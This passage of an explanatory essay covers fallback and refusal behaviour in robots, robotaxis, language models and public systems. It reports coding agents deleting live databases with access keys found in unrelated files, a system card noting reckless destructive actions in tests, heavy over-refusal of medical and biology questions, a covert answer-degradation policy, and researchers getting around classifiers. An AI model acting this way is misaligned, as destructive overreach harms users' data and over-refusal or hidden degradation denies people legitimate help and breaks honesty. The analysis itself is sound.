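National rules may follow. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). The regulator NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on performance standards for automated driving and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

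### The freezing robot

Robots that move among people can get stuck even when nothing is broken. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense enough crowd, a robot's planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, even where a person could easily walk through.

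Suppose a robot rejects any path with more than a 5% risk of collision, and each person near the path has a 1% chance of stepping into the way. With *n* people acting independently, the risk is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

This is 4.9% for five people and 5.9% for six, so a sixth person is enough to stop the robot.

Trautman and Krause argued that the main cause of the problem is that the software treats people as if they would ignore the robot, which predicting each person's movements more precisely does not fix. People in a crowd make room for one another. If nine in ten of the people who would otherwise collide with the robot step aside, the risk per person falls to 0.1%, and the robot can pass 51 people before it reaches the same limit.

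*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), by Trautman, Jeremy Ma, Richard Murray and Krause, later tested this idea in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, even though its assumption about people was more cautious.

A robot that relies on people to step aside shifts some of the work of avoiding a collision onto them. A blind person may not see it coming, and a small child may not know what to do. The robot therefore has to keep checking that people are making room and be able to stop in time if they aren't.

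Standing still can also put people in danger. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot blocked the kerb ramp ahead of her, leaving her stuck in the road as the lights changed. The robot was apparently waiting to cross, so its software may have been working as intended. A planner that counts only collisions as harm would not have counted the blocked ramp.

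### Emergency stops for legged robots

An emergency stop button on a factory machine normally cuts power to the motors. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power at once. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power, while in category 2 it stops but stays powered. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1.

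A category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, works well for a conveyor belt because the belt stays where it is without power. A two-legged robot has to adjust its motors constantly to stay upright, so the same stop makes it collapse. Someone who presses the emergency stop button because the robot is too close may bring it down on top of them. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 4.8 metres.

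A category 1 stop gives the robot time to sit or kneel before its power is cut. Boston Dynamics' software for its four-legged robot Spot offers both an immediate power cut and a stop in which the robot settles on the ground before losing power. Settling is harder for a two-legged robot on a staircase or with a heavy box in its arms. It also requires a working control system, and a faulty control system may be the reason someone pressed the stop button. The robot therefore needs an immediate power cut as a last resort, much as Cruise's cars stopped in lane when they lost their main driving system.

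Safety standards have not kept up with robots that must balance to stay upright. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received a major update in 2025 but deals mostly with robot arms. That year ISO was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, including legged ones. Without an agreed way to show that a robot stops and falls safely, the simplest protection is to keep people further away than the robot can fall. This works in a fenced part of a warehouse, but it rules out much of what people want humanoid robots for, such as helping an elderly person out of bed.

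### When stopping is a good default

Engineers have good reasons to make stopping the default for cars. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so halving a car's speed removes three quarters of the energy, and stopping removes the rest. Braking also works when much else has failed, because a car can stop in its lane without a reliable map or a good prediction of what other drivers will do. Because stopping needs so little information, it is useful in many failures that designers didn't foresee.

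After a collision, moving slowly is a poor substitute for stopping. While dragging the woman, the Cruise car had at most about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had when it hit her, but Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse.

The argument for stopping assumes that the machine is stable when still, that the place where it stops is reasonably safe, and that nobody urgently needs the space. It fails for a car on a railway crossing or in rising floodwater. It is weaker when an ambulance is behind the stopped car, especially if the car hasn't hit anything and its sensors show that the road beside it is clear.

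Designers can handle many of these cases by separating the decision to stop from the decision to move again. After a collision, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and under it. If it has stopped only because its software could not determine how to proceed, a remote operator or a police officer should be able to move it within a minute or two.

Stopping and waiting for remote help works only if someone is free to help. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars across the city at once, while emergency crews also needed to reach the company. California's new law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the peak number of simultaneous remote assistance sessions. Companies will also need enough staff to answer.

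## What language models and agents do when they refuse or fail

When a language model declines to help, most of the harm usually falls on the person who asked, whereas a driverless car that stops in the wrong place may harm strangers. A company that considers a request dangerous has four main options. It can refuse, give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, pass the request to a weaker model, or make the answer worse without telling the user.

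When a model refuses a harmless request, the user has to look elsewhere. A partial answer may be all the user needs, for instance if a student wants to know what a nerve agent does to the body but not how to make one. An answer from a weaker model may be somewhat worse. A secretly degraded answer can do far more harm, because the user may build on it for weeks and look for the fault in their own work. If the request is malicious, the harm from any help the model gives falls on the attacker's victims.

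An answer from a weaker method can also be worse than a refusal. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software that sorts patients by urgency from descriptions in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An early version fell back on keyword matching when no AI model was available. In one test, this fallback confidently sent most critical cases to the routine queue, though the developers can no longer reproduce the exact figures. They removed it because they reasoned that nobody reassesses a patient the software has already sorted. Without a model, the software now tells staff to assess the patient themselves.

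### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company feared it could also help people develop biological weapons. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic wrote that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

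According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps automatically switched flagged requests to Opus, but the interface for developers blocked them unless the developer had set up a fallback. The same trigger therefore led to harsher treatment for some customers than for others.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, though it got a normal answer a day later. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist who models diseases, said that the software switched models at the start of nearly every session, even after "Hello". This may be because the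 classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and saved memories, and not only what the user types.

Anthropic blocked such a wide range of biology requests mainly because harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The company said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason. People try to trick classifiers, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous material.

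This is a reasonable defence if the harm is a possible epidemic, but the benefits and burdens of the margin fall on different people. Everyone gains some protection and Anthropic can start selling the model sooner, while the false positives affect biologists and patients, who may also be charged for them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that customers are charged for some requests that the company blocks before producing any output, including those flagged for biology. Anthropic does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It charges separately for the older model's answer, with a credit for part of the cost of switching.

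After a flagged request triggers the switch, the app keeps using the older model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Even then, the original message may set off the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword it.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic initially treated requests about developing advanced language models differently. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the original policy in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). If someone asked for help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems to train a large model, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without notifying the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about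 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would also restrict people willing to break them.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that developing language models is hard to separate from studying their safety, so the classifier could hinder safety research too.

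The low rate of 0.03% is little reassurance when the degradation is secret, because a researcher who gets poor advice about training a model can't tell whether Fable made an ordinary mistake, the idea is bad, or Anthropic weakened the answer. Everyone working on topics close to the restricted subject has to consider all three possibilities, including people whose answers Anthropic did not weaken.

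Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, and flagged requests now visibly go to an Opus model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard because each notice shows them which wording to avoid, so it takes time to build one that withstands many different attempts. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard so that it could target requests more narrowly, release the model quickly and cause very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

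A comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes a false positive in which a user asked Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a machine learning paper and got Opus instead. Opus did the work well enough that the user would not have noticed the switch if a notice had not disclosed it. The false positive did the user little harm, but the comment suggests that a hidden downgrade would be hard to detect.

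The increase in false positives may not have lasted. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page lists language model development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but doesn't give the rates.

### Harmless questions that set off the safeguards

*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests. A well-known example from older tests is a model that won't explain how to "kill" a computer program. Fable 5's system card reports very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. Outside researchers found much more over-refusal in medicine, where classifiers screened exchanges between the user and the model.

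For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions into Anthropic's website during Fable's first four days. Fable passed 243 (48.6%) to Opus before starting an answer. It began answering another 21 but stopped partway through, which the researchers considered more worrying because the missing part may contain the warning. Fable answered the remaining 236 in full.

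Fable's choice of which questions to answer often seemed arbitrary. It answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus. It also sent Opus 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer", but none of the 21 questions about treatment. The researchers did not record how well Opus answered, so their figures measure how often users lost access to the newer model, not how often they went without help. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 19% of the same set of questions, mostly ones that Fable had answered, and offered no second model.

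The 48.6% figure is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which covers sessions on all subjects. If 6% of sessions contained one health question and Fable rerouted half of those, health questions would cause a fallback in 3% of all sessions. An average across all users can therefore be small even when a safeguard affects half of one group's questions.

The developers' interface blocked refused questions by default, so users got no answer. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable refused 17.4% of questions based on American medical licensing exams, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 questions that Fable refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three of the other models.

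On a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then removed a line from the prompt that cast the model as a specialist's assistant, and it still refused 1,011. With the line removed, it refused nearly every case in a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders in children, but only about half in a collection that included many autoimmune diseases in adults. A doctor treating a child with a rare metabolic disease would have had the least help from the model. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusals across the collections add up to 1,011, the total under the new one.)

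*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a smaller pseudonymous test, found that Fable blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of 15 virology questions. With so few questions, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The result still reflects poorly on a safeguard against biological weapons, because it blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes.

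### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5's safeguards first became stricter for cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's classifiers, and Anthropic suspended it. When the model returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

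In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the reduction applied evenly to the 500 health questions, the share that Fable passed to another model would fall from 48.6% to about 7%. Fable should now usually answer questions about symptoms and lab results itself. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research. It has set up a programme that gives approved scientists fuller access.

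Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that programmers would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had also decided to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities, which allowed some requests it would previously have considered correct to block. The reduction therefore doesn't mean that the classifier had become 60% more accurate.

Customers had given Anthropic a commercial reason to make these changes. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A business can switch AI suppliers more easily than a family can switch tax authorities, so complaints may correct this kind of false positive faster than they do HMRC's.

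### Whose score is it?

Rerouting also made Fable 5 difficult to test, because some of the answers came from another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score, some counted every refusal as a failure, and others reported both scores. In one version of the software, evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

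How refusals were scored made a large difference on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% with Opus as a fallback, which put it in second place. With refusals counted as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and came 94th. The 37.62-point difference means that Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, the scoring method changed the result by only 0.22 points, so a reader who saw only that index could not tell that Fable was refusing so many science questions.

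Refusals could affect even subjects with no obvious connection to weapons. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested whether models could work out patterns from examples. The safety classifier reduced Fable 5's result by about 16%. A later model, Claude Opus 5, refused all 27 questions in a trial run, so the researchers could not measure it. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined system scored 0.92, compared with 0.74 for Opus 4.8 alone.

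Both scores are useful. The score with fallback is closest to what app users get, and the score without it is closest to what developers get by default. Neither measures what the underlying model can do, which matters for judging how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Both can go out of date when Anthropic adjusts a classifier, even if the model stays the same.

### OpenAI's safe completions

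Anthropic's classifiers mostly determine which model answers, whereas OpenAI has tried to change the answer itself. It trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent, which works badly when the intent is unclear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how much energy is needed to ignite a firework mixture. The user could be planning a display or a bomb, and the older model o3 gave full technical details.

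In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method they used for GPT-5. They scored the safety of the model's answer, whereas earlier training had taught the model to guess whether the user was malicious. The reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, and more serious violations get a lower safety score. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains what the model won't do and offers a safe alternative.

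Suppose helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied to give the reward. A full recipe might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, only slightly more than the recipe. General safety advice with a suggestion to consult the manufacturer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer this partial answer. A flat reward for refusing would not train it to make refusals useful.

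The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3 and, because those two differed in many other ways, also trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new. In both comparisons, the models trained with the new method were more helpful, and they were safer on requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses. Their unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

These results come from OpenAI's own tests. A patient attacker can ask for several harmless-looking partial answers and combine them, which a classifier that reads the whole conversation might catch. The training also relies on the model's judgement, which attackers try to manipulate. The two approaches can work together, with separate classifiers for the few subjects where a mistake could kill thousands and partial answers for the rest, so that a person asking about blue lips is neither refused nor sent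 to a weaker model.

### Agents that make an error worse

An agent has more ways to fail than a chatbot because it can change files, databases and other people's systems. If it runs into an error partway through a job, it has to choose whether to stop, ask or attempt a repair.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. It was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume through the hosting company, Railway, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. It didn't check whether the live system also used that volume.

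The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, and the most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. The original error had only delayed a test, but the deletion left rental firms with no record of bookings for customers arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than intended. Those permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it tried to fix the system that way. Amazon later required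 a second person to review such access.

Deleting and rebuilding is often good practice in programming. A developer who breaks a test database can recreate it in minutes, and an agent may have learned this habit from thousands of examples. The habit becomes dangerous when the agent is wrong about what it is deleting. Suppose asking a person takes ten minutes and deleting the wrong database loses 1,000 hours of work. Even if deletion would otherwise fix the error immediately, asking is better unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 6,000. An agent that hasn't checked where a storage volume is in use can't be nearly that confident.

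A model can recognize that a case is unusual and still not choose the fallback. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) gave models several specific options and a fallback for cases that fit none of them. In one comparison, limited to inputs the model could classify correctly, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when that was a specific option but only 23.1% of the time when it was the fallback. Telling a model the correct category did not solve the problem. These were sorting tasks rather than computer repairs, but they suggest that developers have to train and test the choice to stop separately from the ability to recognize unusual cases.

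Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, acknowledges that in tests the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is significantly less likely to go outside its test environment when a task is otherwise impossible. But Anthropic would like to test more impossible tasks, where an agent's only good option is to give up.

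Some benchmarks examine what agents do after a tool fails. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), by Huang, Fang and colleagues, distinguishes the agent's own mistakes from faults in the tool. Under its criteria, an agent should correct its own mistakes. If the tool is broken, the agent should retry a limited number of times, then move on to another part of the task or stop and tell the user. This gives agents credit for responding sensibly to failure, but it doesn't measure damage outside the task. *ClashBench* does count such damage, and found agents wrecking other running tasks to finish their own, but its errors all come from conflicts over resources.

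Better judgement would help agents avoid bad repairs, and companies can also limit the damage those repairs do. If PocketOS's access key had worked only for the job it was made for, the agent couldn't have deleted the volume. If Railway had waited a day before erasing it, Crane could have cancelled the deletion. A company can also require approval only for irreversible actions, which are rare enough in most jobs that someone may still read each request. People asked to approve every command would find it tiresome and soon approve requests without reading them.

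## Putting cases in a queue

An institution can harm people just by making them wait, as RBS did when nobody answered Miss O's request for a call.

Dealing with urgent cases first is usually sensible, but it makes everyone else wait longer. How much longer depends heavily on how busy the system is.

### Why the low-priority wait grows so fast

Suppose a caseworker always takes urgent cases first, but finishes the current case before starting another. The *load* is the share of the caseworker's time that incoming cases require. Let *ρ*₁ be the load from urgent cases, *ρ* the total load, and *W*₀ the average work left on the current case when a new one arrives.

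A new urgent case has to wait for the current case and for the urgent cases already in the queue. If urgent cases wait *W*₁ on average, the ones in the queue contain *ρ*₁*W*₁ of work. So *W*₁ = *W*₀ + *ρ*₁*W*₁, which gives

*W*₁ = *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ*₁).

A low-priority case has to wait for all of this work too. It also waits for the low-priority cases ahead of it and for every urgent case that arrives in the meantime. If its average wait is *W*₂, these add *ρW*₂ of work, so *W*₂ = *W*₁ + *ρW*₂ and

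*W*₂ = *W*₀ / ((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*)).

Alan Cobham published this result in 1954. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that nobody gives up waiting.

If urgent cases take up half of the caseworker's time, they wait 2*W*₀, however many low-priority cases there are. Low-priority cases wait 20*W*₀ at a total load of 0.9 and 100*W*₀ at 0.98. For example, if cases take ten minutes on average and vary a good deal in length, *W*₀ is about 9 minutes at a load of 0.9 and 9.8 minutes at 0.98. The urgent wait then rises from 18 minutes to just under 20, which a manager who monitors only urgent cases would hardly notice, while the low-priority wait rises from 3 hours to more than 16.

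Priorities don't reduce the total amount of waiting if both kinds of case take equally long. At a load of 0.98, everyone would wait 50*W*₀ on average if the caseworker took cases in order of arrival. With priorities, urgent cases wait 2*W*₀ and the others 100*W*₀, and the overall average is still 50*W*₀. This is worthwhile if an hour's delay does more harm to an urgent case. It is less so if the low-priority cases have deadlines, such as a benefit claim that must be paid before the rent is due. The office could raise a case's priority as it gets older. It could also add a little capacity. If the caseworker worked 9% faster, low-priority cases would wait less than a fifth as long.

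### The San Francisco blackout

In *correlated triggering*, a shared cause sends many cases into the failure branch at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, and some got in the way of emergency crews.

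According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, lights began failing around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases.

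The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing, states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area.

A queue grows for as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose a company's staff can handle 1,500 requests an hour and 4,000 arrive. After one hour, 2,500 requests are still waiting, so a car that requests help then will wait 100 minutes. If requests drop to 500 an hour, staff will need another two and a half hours to clear the backlog. Waymo's actual queue was probably much shorter than in this example, since there were only 829 cars and a waiting car would have little need to send another request.

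Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that how a company manages requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of such a jam can't move until the one in front does, even if staff answer its request, so they need to see the cars' positions, not just a list of requests.

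The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for helping emergency crews with stuck cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold.

Some experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The power outage was also foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," said Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator NHTSA, in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

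Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking and waiting is cautious when one car is at a dark traffic light, but the same rule in hundreds of cars helped to block a city's streets.

### Waymo's fix and the Senate inquiry

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars send fewer requests. A Waymo manager said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars in the area can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it told the city it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

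In the invented example, if nine in ten of the 4,000 requests disappeared, the staff could easily handle the other 400, but cars would cross more intersections without a human check. This tradeoff seems reasonable, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed and how much harm the waiting did. Human advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

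But the fix deals with only one shared cause. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after a storm left several cars stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A more general safeguard would take cars off the road automatically once requests wait longer than a minute or two, whatever the reason.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey began an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies that develop driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from his office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in, which outsiders need to know to estimate the staff's workload. Waymo did disclose that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers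 for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). If each request takes a minute to answer, 70 people can handle 4,200 an hour, or one per car every 43 minutes. That may be plenty on a normal day, but in a blackout a car can reach another traffic light without power every few blocks.

The report focuses more on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and worker. Waymo's latency averages 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. That difference could matter for a car moving through a hazard, but it is trivial for one that has been standing at an intersection for two minutes because no worker is free.

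Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, though he accepted that remote workers may be an important backup. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, he also promised a bill setting standards for the workers' location and qualifications, latency and reporting. The standards he listed don't include how many workers a company needs in an emergency, which mattered most in San Francisco.

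### Women rated low-risk in Spain

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used software called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software rates the risk of another attack. Officers can change the rating but accept it about 95% of the time.

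Police use the ratings to ration their time. A police union says that some officers are responsible for more than 100 women, which would leave less than 24 minutes a week for each in a 40-hour week. The table shows the main measures in the current police protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), with caseloads from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

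| Rating | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Contact in person or by phone, safety advice, a request that the man hand over any licensed guns |
| Medium | 14,753 | Occasional checks at her home, her workplace and her children's schools, and an escort to court if needed |
| High | 988 | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking |
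| Extreme | 23 | Constant police protection in person and intensive monitoring of the man |

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, reports that Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. She obtained a restraining order, but he largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death.

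A low rating can also influence people outside the police. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

The Times used judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 to find the risk ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk.

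### Why 55 of 98 is not an error rate

Most women in VioGén have a low rating. Figures in Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer's *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial* imply that negligible and low ratings made up between 85% and 96% of active cases at the end of each year from 2010 to 2022. If the ratings had nothing to do with danger, about nine in ten of the women killed would have had one of these two ratings, but the actual share was much lower. The ratings of the women killed therefore do not show that VioGén gets more than half of the dangerous cases wrong, or that its ratings are no better than a coin toss.

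Suppose 90,000 women have a low rating and 10,000 have a higher one. If 1 in 10,000 of the low-rated women is killed, and 7 in 10,000 of the others, 9 low-rated women and 7 others die. The low-rated group then accounts for 56% of the deaths, the same share as in the Times's count, although its members are one-seventh as likely to be killed. The true difference in danger may be greater, because women with higher ratings get more protection, which probably prevents some killings.

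This comparison is rough. The caseload figures show ratings at the end of the year, while the judicial reports may show earlier ones. The Interior Ministry says that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The 98 women are only part of the 247 killed after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and 2024, and the ministry has declined to release the ratings of all 247.

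Calculating how often a low rating is wrong requires knowing how many women received it and what happened to them. Ministry figures reported by the Times come closer to this. About 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% with a low one reported being harmed again. These figures leave out attacks that women didn't report, but even a 14% chance of another attack is hardly low in the ordinary sense.

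The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Some of that fall may have other causes, but ranking cases probably helps when the police can't protect everyone. Better ranking would save some women, but the low-rated group is so large that some women in it will still die, so the minimum protection that group gets matters a great deal.

Spain changed that minimum in 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version of VioGén can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. At the end of 2024, 43,595 women's cases had that rating. Their cases were reviewed every three months, but the women received police protection only if officers considered it necessary. Women with the lowest rating now receive protective measures automatically.

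The sorting has changed less. At the end of 2024, 86% of active cases were rated negligible or low, and in October 2025, 85% were rated low. Whether women are safer depends partly on whether the police have time for the extra work. The protocol lets them phone instead of visiting, depending on their resources.

### Demoted posts

Social media companies also use low priority as a penalty, by *demoting* posts so they appear lower in people's feeds. Search Engine Land lists clickbait and spam among the material Meta demotes. Demotion is milder than deletion, but a shop owner whose posts are demoted by mistake may notice only that customers have stopped coming, and not know that there is a decision to appeal.

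Demotion can also fail without the public noticing. In October 2021, Facebook engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Heath (2022) reports in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* that a fault was promoting posts that Facebook should have demoted after outside fact-checkers reviewed them. Views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The fault lasted until March 2022 and affected up to half of all News Feed views, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*.

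The fact-checkers had done their job, so more accurate fact-checking would not have helped. If Facebook had failed to delete a banned post, anyone could have found it and complained. But a demoted post is supposed to stay online, so a user who saw one could not tell that Facebook was showing it to more people instead of fewer.

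## Why mistakes about rejected cases go unseen

A bank that lets a fraudulent payment through usually hears about it, because the customer notices the charge and complains. If it blocks an honest payment, it may never find out. The customer may use another card, and the bank can't tell whether anyone would have disputed the blocked payment. Similarly, a lender learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

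Researchers use the term *selective labels* for the problem that arises when the true outcome of a case, its "label", is visible only for cases decided one way. When a bank uses a filter to block suspicious payments, each fraud it misses appears in its accounts as a loss, but most wrongly blocked payments leave no trace there. A manager who responds to the visible mistakes will therefore keep making the filter stricter.

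Mistakes in the failure branch can also stay hidden because its code rarely runs, or because a metric counts every rejection as a success.

### From biopsies to bail

Medical researchers call a version of this problem *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983).

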